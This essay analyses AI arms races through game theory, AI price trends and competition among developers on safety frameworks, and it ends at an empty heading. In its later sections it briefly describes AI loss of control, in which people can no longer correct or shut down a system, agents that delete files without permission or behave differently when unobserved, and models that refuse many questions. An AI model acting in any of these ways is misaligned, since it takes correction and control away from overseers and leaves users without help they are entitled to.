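# Gratuitous arms races in AI development: which competitive dynamics are dangerous and which are productive

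## What makes a race gratuitous

A gratuitous AI arms race is a contest to build more capable systems that leaves both the contestants and the public worse off than if every contestant had slowed down. Much of the competition in AI instead lowers prices and rewards reliable products, and the public has little reason to want less of it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because in both, companies hire, spend and release new models as fast as they can.

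Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, compete for customers, staff and technical leads. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The two countries also compete as states for the economic and military power they expect AI to bring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump on the stakes, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

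### Competition, races and arms races

Competition is any case in which several parties want something that they cannot all have in full. A race is a competition in which much of the reward depends on arriving first. An arms race is an open-ended rivalry in which each side builds up in response to the other and measures its position relative to the other, so both can spend heavily and end up where they started. The Cold War is the standard example. According to the Krugman and Wells textbook from Macmillan, the United States and the Soviet Union spent huge sums on weapons for 40 years, neither gained a decisive advantage, and both would have been better off spending less. Mateusz points out in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that a side that gains relative power may still end up worse off in absolute terms than when it began.

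The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that "race" is the wrong word for AI development, because a race implies a finish line and AI has none. In their view, knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to be decisive. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without disclosing the method, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. The exception Arbel and Tokson consider is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that a small lead might compound into a lasting one. They doubt that the gains would compound that strongly, but if they are wrong, AI development does have a finish line.

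In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. AI development produces both. A price cut by one company helps people who never dealt with its rivals, and a serious accident would hurt people who never bought an AI product. The entry on AI arms races on the forum LessWrong points out that if the gains go to whoever builds the system and the risks fall on the whole world, the builder has a reason to trade safety for speed.

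### Why the rivals' own wishes prove nothing

Even if every AI company would privately prefer a slower race, it does not follow that the race does harm. The members of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, also want less rivalry. But each is tempted to undercut the others, and when the agreement falls apart, they all earn less. Consumers benefit because they pay lower prices, according to an economics textbook from Macmillan. The firms' own calculation of profit and loss leaves consumers out, according to 1cademy's study notes on the CORE Econ textbook.

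So the test has to include effects on the public. Competition is productive when its gains to users and the public exceed the harm it adds, even if the rivals would prefer less of it. A gratuitous race leaves both the participants and everyone else worse off.

In a mixed case, the racers get what they want but outsiders bear the harm. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, wrote in Time in 2023 that most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors may care a great deal. A race that suits its participants but endangers others is more like pollution. It isn't gratuitous by the working definition, but the case for restraining it can be just as strong as for a gratuitous race.

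### A worked example

Two developers are building the same new system. Each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The prize is worth 100, and a disaster destroys it for both. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if only one is fast, and 25% if both are. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the developers make the same choice, they split the prize. Two careful developers each expect half of 95, or 47.5, and two fast ones each expect half of 75, or 37.5, so both prefer the careful outcome by 10 points. If only one is fast, the prize survives 80% of the time, which leaves an expected 80 to divide. Whether the developers reach the careful outcome depends on how much of that 80 the fast one takes.

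| Share taken by a lone fast developer | The fast one expects | The careful one expects | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 16 | Fast (64 beats 47.5) | Fast (37.5 beats 16) |
| 55% | 44 | 36 | Careful (47.5 beats 44) | Fast (37.5 beats 36) |
| 51% | 40.8 | 39.2 | Careful (47.5 beats 40.8) | Careful (39.2 beats 37.5) |

At 80%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and end up with 37.5 each. If both had held back, each would have got 47.5.

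At 55%, each side does best by copying its rival. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both sides being careful and both being fast can each persist, because neither side gains by changing its pace alone.

At 51% being careful is better in every case. A developer that goes fast anyway has made a mistake.

With these odds of disaster, the stag hunt begins when the lone fast developer takes about 53% of the prize, and the prisoner's dilemma begins at a little over 59%. A fairly small disagreement about how much the winner takes can therefore lead two observers to conclude that developers are playing different games. This may partly explain why people who agree about the dangers of AI still disagree about whether racing makes sense.

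The table covers only the developers. Suppose that the faster pace brings the public benefits worth 50, from cheaper services and earlier medicines, and that a disaster would mean a public loss of 100. Going from two careful developers to two fast ones adds 20 percentage points of risk, an expected public loss of 20. The developers together lose another 20. Speed still produces a net gain of 10, so developers who ask for a truce are behaving like a cartel. If a disaster would instead mean a public loss of 1,000, the expected public loss rises to 200 and the same race is gratuitous.

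### Three kinds of gratuitous race, and what each calls for

A race with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma calls for a rule that binds every competitor at once, because each developer gains by breaking a promise even if the other keeps it. The penalty for breaking the rule must be large enough to change each developer's choice. In the 80% case, any penalty above 21.5 on going fast makes Careful the better option whatever the rival does.

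Economists have described milder ways to restrain rivals. Those who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating in the next round. Dixit and Nalebuff add that a large player with much to lose may hold back even when it knows smaller ones will cheat, as Saudi Arabia has done in the oil cartel OPEC. These restraints may not carry over well to AI development. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, stress that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks, would end the game. If rivals may never face each other again, the threat of later punishment does little to deter cheating.

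Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a contest between states for superintelligence is a stag hunt, a situation in which cooperation depends on trust, because racing risks war and loss of control over the technology, and no state wants to run those risks. Each state needs confidence that the other will hold back too. One side can offer a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate if the other does, and verification (checking that a party is keeping an agreement) makes that promise credible.

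The same authors show how a sensible government could race without that confidence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory at least as bad as a disaster, it builds. This reasoning is rational, but it takes China's conduct as given.

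How much trust a developer needs depends on the stakes. In the 55% case, a developer does better to be careful if it sees more than a 30% chance that its rival is careful. If the fast developer's share is 58% instead, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises to 78%. A stag hunt can therefore still be hard to solve. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are stable when the shared risk outweighs the gain from speed, and rivals who cannot check on each other may well settle into mutual acceleration, which is worse.

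The third kind of gratuitous race results from error, and the remedy is correct information. In the 51% case, no belief about what the rival is doing justifies going fast, so a developer that does so must be wrong about the stakes. It might think that speed is safer than it is, or that a faster rival would win most of the prize. In the 55% case, a developer that wrongly believes its rival is going fast will go fast itself. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) illustrates the remedy with the example of eating sand. Almost nobody does it, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know that it is bad for them. If building a certain kind of AI were bad for the builder, spreading that knowledge might achieve most of what an agreement would.

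Real rivals are rarely as evenly matched as these two. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find an uneven case in which the leader does best to pause, while the laggard, with a small chance of overtaking, does best to race. Reassuring the laggard about the leader's intentions would not change this. The laggard would have reason to pause only if it feared a disaster more or wanted the lead less.

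### People racing, and incentives to race

Many people are building AI very fast, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not show that going fast is their best move, even selfishly. This challenges the usual argument for speed, which is that rivals are racing, so anyone who slows down loses. Grace imagines champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers; their play does not make the event a chess tournament. In a second analogy, several cities each haul a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one. Other cities' hauling is a poor reason to join in when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

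The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

Grace's earlier essay supports this with a small game. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. With no danger, this is an ordinary arms race and everyone builds. If any building is certain to destroy everything, nobody has a reason to build. With a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best to copy the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, it is a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Few people think the danger is that high, but the threshold is lower when the disaster is worse. The 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma* sets the value of a mutual pause at zero and uses *W* for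 the winner's gain, *D* for the loss from disaster and *p* for the chance of disaster. Building while the rival pauses is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which falls below zero once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

One decent reply, from a reader of the post, is that for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living for a very long time. That would make *W* enormous and push the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma. Another, which Grace reports from conversations with friends, is that if a rival with worse values will build the system regardless, even a slim chance of getting there first is very valuable. Grace partly accepts this, agreeing that holding back in the hope of a truce makes little sense against an opponent known to be racing anyway,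 unless the two are also talking.

The racers' behaviour should also count as some evidence, since companies that stake billions on speed probably know something about what being first is worth to them. But they have much less evidence about the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has built such a system before, and that chance determines whether Grace's horse is worth having.

### Questions that sort a case

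The benefit of being first depends on whether a lead lasts. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, the fast developer's share is close to half, and it gains little by racing. If a lead compounds, the 80% row is more accurate.

The example assumes that faster development is less safe. If the chance of disaster were 5% at any pace, two fast developers would lose nothing by hurrying, and the public would get the benefits sooner. Abraham and colleagues list the link between speed and risk among the assumptions that, if false, could change the best strategy.

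A developer has more reason to hold back when it shares in the harm. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a harm to both the developer and its rival, so a developer that expects to suffer from it has some reason to slow down. Harm that falls only on outsiders doesn't affect the developers' payoffs. In that case, only a rule or a price imposed from outside can slow the rivals down, however much they trust each other and however good their information is.

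What the rival is actually doing is the easiest of the four questions to get wrong and the most dangerous to guess at. If a developer in the 55% case wrongly believes its rival is moving fast, it will speed up, and the rival, on seeing this, will have a good reason to do the same.

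## What market competition between AI developers gives the public

In the worked example above, the public gained 50 points of benefit from a faster pace. In the real market, the benefit is clearest in prices. Developers mostly charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. An answer of the same quality now costs a small fraction of what it did two years ago.

### Lower prices

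Researchers measure how fast AI is getting cheaper by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Price lists alone don't account for improvements in the models. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI tracked prices this way on six benchmarks and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put this fall at more than 280-fold.

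Prices per token overstate how much cheaper newer models are, though, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can use many more tokens per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. By this measure, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

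Technology would have pushed prices down even without rivalry, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that host one can't charge much more than it costs them. The fall in open-weight prices should therefore reflect technology alone, and any faster fall across all models should reflect shrinking profit margins. Applying their method to their figures gives these yearly factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding:

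| Benchmark | Total fall | Better methods | Cheaper hardware | Thinner margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 3.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7× | 3.3× | 1.4× | 2.5× |

The estimates in the last column are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and from 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight ones, so the true effect of thinner margins could easily be zero. The column also leaves out much of what competition does. Competition pushes developers to pass savings on to customers, because a rival could otherwise undercut them. A monopolist that halved its costs would have little reason to halve its prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V2, a cheap Chinese model that lowered the market's benchmark price. A release like that limits what closed providers can charge for a given quality,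 even if none of their customers leave.

Customers who stay with an old model save little, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a cheaper one that does the same job. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the prices of unchanged models, as statistical agencies do for software, and found a fall of only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half each year, according to the paper's September 2026 draft. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by market tier and found a similar pace, with prices in the cheapest tier halving every 1.1 years. These rates are far below Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, probably in part because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each moment, while Zhu and Du follow the wider market.

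Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, against a total of 0.73. The price of a fixed test score has clearly collapsed, but the effect on the cost of real work is much less certain.

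### Better products and more than one line of research

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, competitive pressure is shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in real work as the gap between the top models narrows. Some customers may also reward safety, which the next section covers.

Rivalry also gives buyers a choice between cheaper models and more capable ones. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reviews OpenAI's own results for the two models, in which Luna won on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that cover professional work and multi-step tasks. Luna was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. A company can save money by using Luna for routine coding, but GPT-5.5 is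 probably the better choice for searching thousands of pages of contracts.

Competing developers can also try several technical approaches at once, which helps only to the extent that the approaches differ. If each method has a 30% chance of working, three laboratories that try three unrelated methods have a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If all three try the same method, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 30% and the research costs three times as much as it would at one laboratory.

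Gundlach and colleagues compared dense models, which use the whole network for every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of it. Among open-weight models, the dense ones gave the best value at the lowest levels of accuracy, while mixture-of-experts models did better at higher levels. The newer models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that architecture caused the result. Still, a single developer that had settled on one design might never have found out where the other was better.

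### The spread of methods and of power

DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared four months after OpenAI's. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI estimated that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A hospital can then run a capable model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. But dangerous abilities spread the same way, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

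The spread of methods also stops any one company from controlling the technology. A sole supplier could raise prices, cut off customers, or decide alone what the most capable AI will do for a government and what it will refuse to do for that government's critics. This concentration of power is the most serious harm from too little competition, and it counts against any plan to make AI safe by letting only one careful company develop it.

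Rivals limit a supplier's power only if customers can leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes how each provider has its own format for connecting a model to other software, so customers who switch have to rebuild those connections. Lock-in can therefore grow even while prices fall. A race can also end in monopoly if the leader's advantage compounds, for example through recursive self-improvement.

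### What economists have found about rivalry and innovation

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, compared the patents of British companies with profit margins in their industries between 1973 and 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms are level, stronger competition reduces the profits of both, which gives each more reason to innovate and get ahead. But a firm that has fallen behind can usually hope only to catch up, and stronger competition between level firms reduces what it would earn by doing so. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and a follower that has little reason to innovate, and innovation drops.

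With the top AI models so close together, developers should have a strong motive to innovate to escape competition. That is a guess from a theory tested on old British patents. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. The inverted-U curve also describes only how much firms innovate, and more innovation is not always better for the public.

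*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models that problem as a patent race in which one firm wins the prize and the others get nothing. Each firm pays for research at the start, and the amount it pays determines its rate of success per year. If *V* is the prize, *r* the interest rate, *h* the firm's own success rate and *H* the combined rate of its rivals, the firm's expected winnings are *Vh*/(*r* + *h* + *H*). A small increase in *h* raises those winnings by *V*(*r* + *H*)/(*r* + *h* + *H*)² per unit of increase.

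The discovery's value to society depends on when it arrives, not on who makes it. For society, the same increase is worth *Vr*/(*r* + *h* + *H*)². It is worth (*r* + *H*)/*r* times as much to the firm. With an interest rate of 10% and rivals whose combined success rate is 50% a year, a little extra speed is worth six times as much to the firm as to society. The difference comes from the chance of winning that the firm takes from its rivals, who are doing the same to it.

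This result assumes that the winner captures the whole value of the discovery. If the public gets more than six times the prize in this example, firms do too little research. AI users may well get a lot of value they don't pay for, because rivals copy each other quickly and prices fall fast. But Loury's model also assumes that nothing can go wrong. If haste makes accidents more likely, the social value of speed is lower than the formula implies and can be negative.

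Dasgupta and Stiglitz found in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980) that when any firm can enter an industry, the firms together may spend more on research than is best for society while each achieves less than it should, because many of them are paying for the same discovery. Frontier AI developers could waste money in the same way, since each pays for its own training runs. The cost of training the largest models is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

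Economists use the term business stealing for profit that a firm gains by taking customers from a rival. Suppose two AI companies split a market that yields $100 million a year in profit. One of them can spend $30 million on an upgrade that raises its share from 50% to 90%. It gains $40 million before the cost of the upgrade, so it comes out $10 million ahead, and its rival is left with $10 million. The rival does better to buy the same upgrade, because it would regain its $50 million share and have $20 million left after paying for the upgrade. Both companies are then back at half the market, and together they have spent $60 million.

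If prices stay the same, society loses $50 million if users value the upgrade at $10 million and gains $140 million if they value it at $200 million. The companies' accounts are the same in both cases.

### Do these gains need the fastest possible frontier?

People benefit from AI by using it, and most of the price drops described above are for models behind the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls. Developers could therefore compete hard on price and reliability while their most advanced capabilities grew more slowly. Under a common limit that bound every competitor at once, none would lose customers to a rival that ignored it.

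A serious objection to this separation is that slowing the frontier would also slow the gains that everyone wants to keep, because sales of today's products help pay for frontier research and each new frontier model helps lower the price of the previous level of capability.

A healthy product market serves customers, but it also feeds the race by helping to finance computing and infrastructure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on these in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Frontier research needs product revenue, but that doesn't show that products need the fastest frontier research. A company that trained less ambitious models would have smaller bills. Price competition won't necessarily slow the race by squeezing profits, since Epoch AI concluded in its August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing is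 unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

Investors may tie low prices to the race at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* highlights the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that companies with backers willing to cover losses can subsidise their users, and suspected that prices would have fallen much more slowly without these subsidies. If those backers are paying for a chance to dominate the market later, slower progress at the frontier might make them less willing to cover losses, and users would pay more.

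The technical half of the objection is also partly right. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right, while in December GPT-5.2, a stronger model, needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to roughly a third in eight months.

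Other savings don't require a stronger model. Engineers can make the same model run faster, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Developers also use distillation, training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. They can use today's best model as the large one to make its level of performance cheaper. Distilled models tend to be more brittle, though, and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

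Roodman and Bye's figures give a rough estimate of how fast costs would keep falling if frontier models stopped improving. The cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Some of that later fall must come from newer frontier models, so 4.7-fold is probably too high an estimate without them. Better chips alone would cut costs about 1.5-fold a year, though chip makers might also invest less if demand from frontier developers weakened. After two years, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $4.50 at the faster rate and $45 at the slower one.

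Pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, should harm users less than that. Its larger harm is that new abilities arrive later. If a stronger model would have helped find a treatment a year sooner, some patients go without it for that year, and cheaper access to the older model does not make up for the delay.

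## When developers compete on safety

AI companies also compete on how safe they are, or at least how safe they look. In a race to the top, rivals raise their safety standards because staff, customers or the public reward them for it. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its standards for fear of losing ground to the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long justified building a technology he considers dangerous by arguing that his company can start a race to the top. If he is right, market pressure could produce some of the restraint that would otherwise require a rule binding every company.

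### How good practice might spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several ways one company's safety work can influence others. Rivals can adopt a safety technique once it is published, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders scrutinise the whole industry. The most unusual way is through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei adds that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

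The hiring story is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small pool of researchers. But it relies on the recollection of an executive who would like it to be true. A rival that becomes interested in a practice may also never adopt it. Recruits can judge a company only by what they can see from outside, which favours published policies over good security. A researcher who picks Anthropic for its safety practices may also end up making its models more capable.

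Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He says a company that is behind still has some of this influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October reply to a critic in which he called it "hugely more effective" at the frontier. The size of that difference matters a great deal, because if a company in second place keeps most of its influence, Anthropic could give up the lead and do less to speed up its rivals.

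Anthropic's best-known success in influencing competitors suggests that a developer may not need the strongest model to spread safety practices. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, yet OpenAI soon adopted a similar policy. This is only one case, and adopting such a policy required little sacrifice at the time.

### Frontier safety frameworks

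Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework, which is a company's written plan for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards as those abilities appear. In a February review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counted its effect on rivals as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

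Rivalry with Anthropic probably helped prompt OpenAI to publish its safety framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind to publish its own in May 2024. No law required either to do so, and both compete with Anthropic for researchers. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so beliefs already shared by people at the two companies may have contributed too.

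Government pressure better explains the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped shape those rules. If so, these policies may have influenced legislators more than rival companies, by showing that such frameworks were feasible.

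Companies have adopted safety frameworks more readily than they have copied the best practices in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 49% for risk governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%, and concludes that companies could improve substantially by adopting practices their peers already use. If competition spread good practices as strongly as Amodei believes, companies would already have adopted more of them. One explanation in the paper is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure. Companies may also be more likely to follow through when outsiders can see whether they have. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies have done best at keeping promises to label AI-made content, for example with watermarks, and worst at keeping promises to secure model weights, the numbers that make up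 a trained model. Outsiders can check for a label much more easily than they can inspect a company's security.

Weaker standards can spread the same way. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, broadened a clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped its commitment to pause, as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They welcome the revision's promise to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable. That promise makes the race to the top company policy, but it doesn't cover safeguards that no rival has adopted.

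### System cards and tests of each other's models

A system card is a report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it added. The practice grew out of model cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2018, so researchers valued such disclosure before the current rivalry. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, critics objected, and Google published it a few weeks later. Rivalry and the threat of scandal probably worked together, because not having a report looked worse when competitors were publishing theirs.

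Anthropic has since introduced Risk Reports, which also assess the overall level of risk and explain why the company chose to proceed. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. If others now follow, it will be hard to attribute the change to rivalry alone, because California's law and the European Union's code already require companies to provide roughly the same information.

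In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined far less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

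No law required this exercise, so it most likely happened because safety researchers at both companies thought it worth doing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for more such cooperation, on the grounds that developers profit from safety only if the market or the fear of regulation demands it. Still, published comparisons can encourage healthy competition, because they show each company and its customers the weaknesses a competitor found. These tests covered models already on sale, so they could not have delayed a dangerous release.

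### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence the institute collected up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company can improve its grade without lowering another's.

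| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F | F |
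| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F | F |

Four of the eight companies with earlier grades got worse, and only Meta improved. This is poor evidence for a strong race to the top, though differences of judgment on a panel of seven can easily shift a grade by half a letter. The leaders do best at sharing information. All nine companies do badly on existential safety, meaning their plans for preventing catastrophe from far more capable systems. Information sharing is easier to improve, because a company can publish a report in weeks, while nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system.

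The Future of Life Institute found some movement of the kind Amodei describes. OpenAI overtook Anthropic in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and working with more outside testers. Elsewhere, regulation looks like the stronger cause of improvement, since five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some made their restraint depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

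The French company Mistral came last despite Europe's stricter rules, which shows that a company can neglect safety for a while even under demanding law. The rules may have been too recent to affect the evidence, which ended in June.

### Which failures customers will pay to avoid

Competition should improve safety when buyers can see a failure, suffer from it themselves, and have time to react before the damage becomes irreversible. An example shows why the first two conditions matter. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. If all of that harm would fall on customers, and half of them can tell that the product is safer, those customers will pay up to $25 million more, so the developer can profit. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on customers, the same half will pay at most $2.5 million more, and the developer will lose at least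 $7.5 million on a measure that brings society a net gain of $40 million.

The third condition is that the industry can learn from its failures. Customers punish an airline after a crash and the airlines that remain improve, but that process doesn't help with a failure that nobody gets to learn from.

Unreliable answers meet these conditions best. A programmer whose AI assistant writes broken code loses an afternoon, knows why, and can try another company's model the next day. Errors in unfamiliar subjects are harder to spot, so customers need independent tests. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. A company choosing an agent to handle its email can use such results. But OpenAI's accuracy test of Claude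 shows that a single score can mislead, because a model can avoid mistakes by refusing to answer.

Competition only partly protects against data leaks. A business suffers when its AI supplier leaks trade secrets, so it has reason to pay for security, and large customers can demand audits before they sign a contract. Small customers usually learn that a supplier's security is poor only after a leak. Nobody can recall leaked data, but one leak seldom ruins everyone, and other customers can still switch. The market works less well for people whose data the supplier holds but who didn't choose it, such as a hospital's patients.

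Misuse usually harms someone other than the customer, and sometimes the customer is the one doing the harm. Safeguards can also annoy honest users, such as a biologist whose ordinary question sets off a filter. Amodei lists Anthropic's strict biological safeguards among its commercially costly choices, which suggests that customers don't pay extra for them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. They probably tolerated the restrictions because they wanted the models. If so, a technical lead can offset the commercial cost of misuse safeguards, but this also gives a company with strict safeguards a strong reason to stay ahead.

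Market competition is least suited to preventing loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Customers would suffer along with everyone else, but one customer's choice of supplier barely changes the risk, so each has little reason to pay more for a safer one. Few customers could judge a developer's safety claims, and in the worst case nobody could switch supplier afterwards. Precautions may also cost more than one company can bear. Anthropic says that the strictest safeguards in its earlier policy might prove impossible without collective action, and cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights currently impossible.

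Competition may still reduce smaller failures of the same kind. Customers complain when an agent ignores an instruction or deletes files without permission, which gives developers a good commercial reason to fix the behaviour. But these fixes may not remove dangerous tendencies that appear only in more capable systems or when nobody is watching.

### The case against Anthropic

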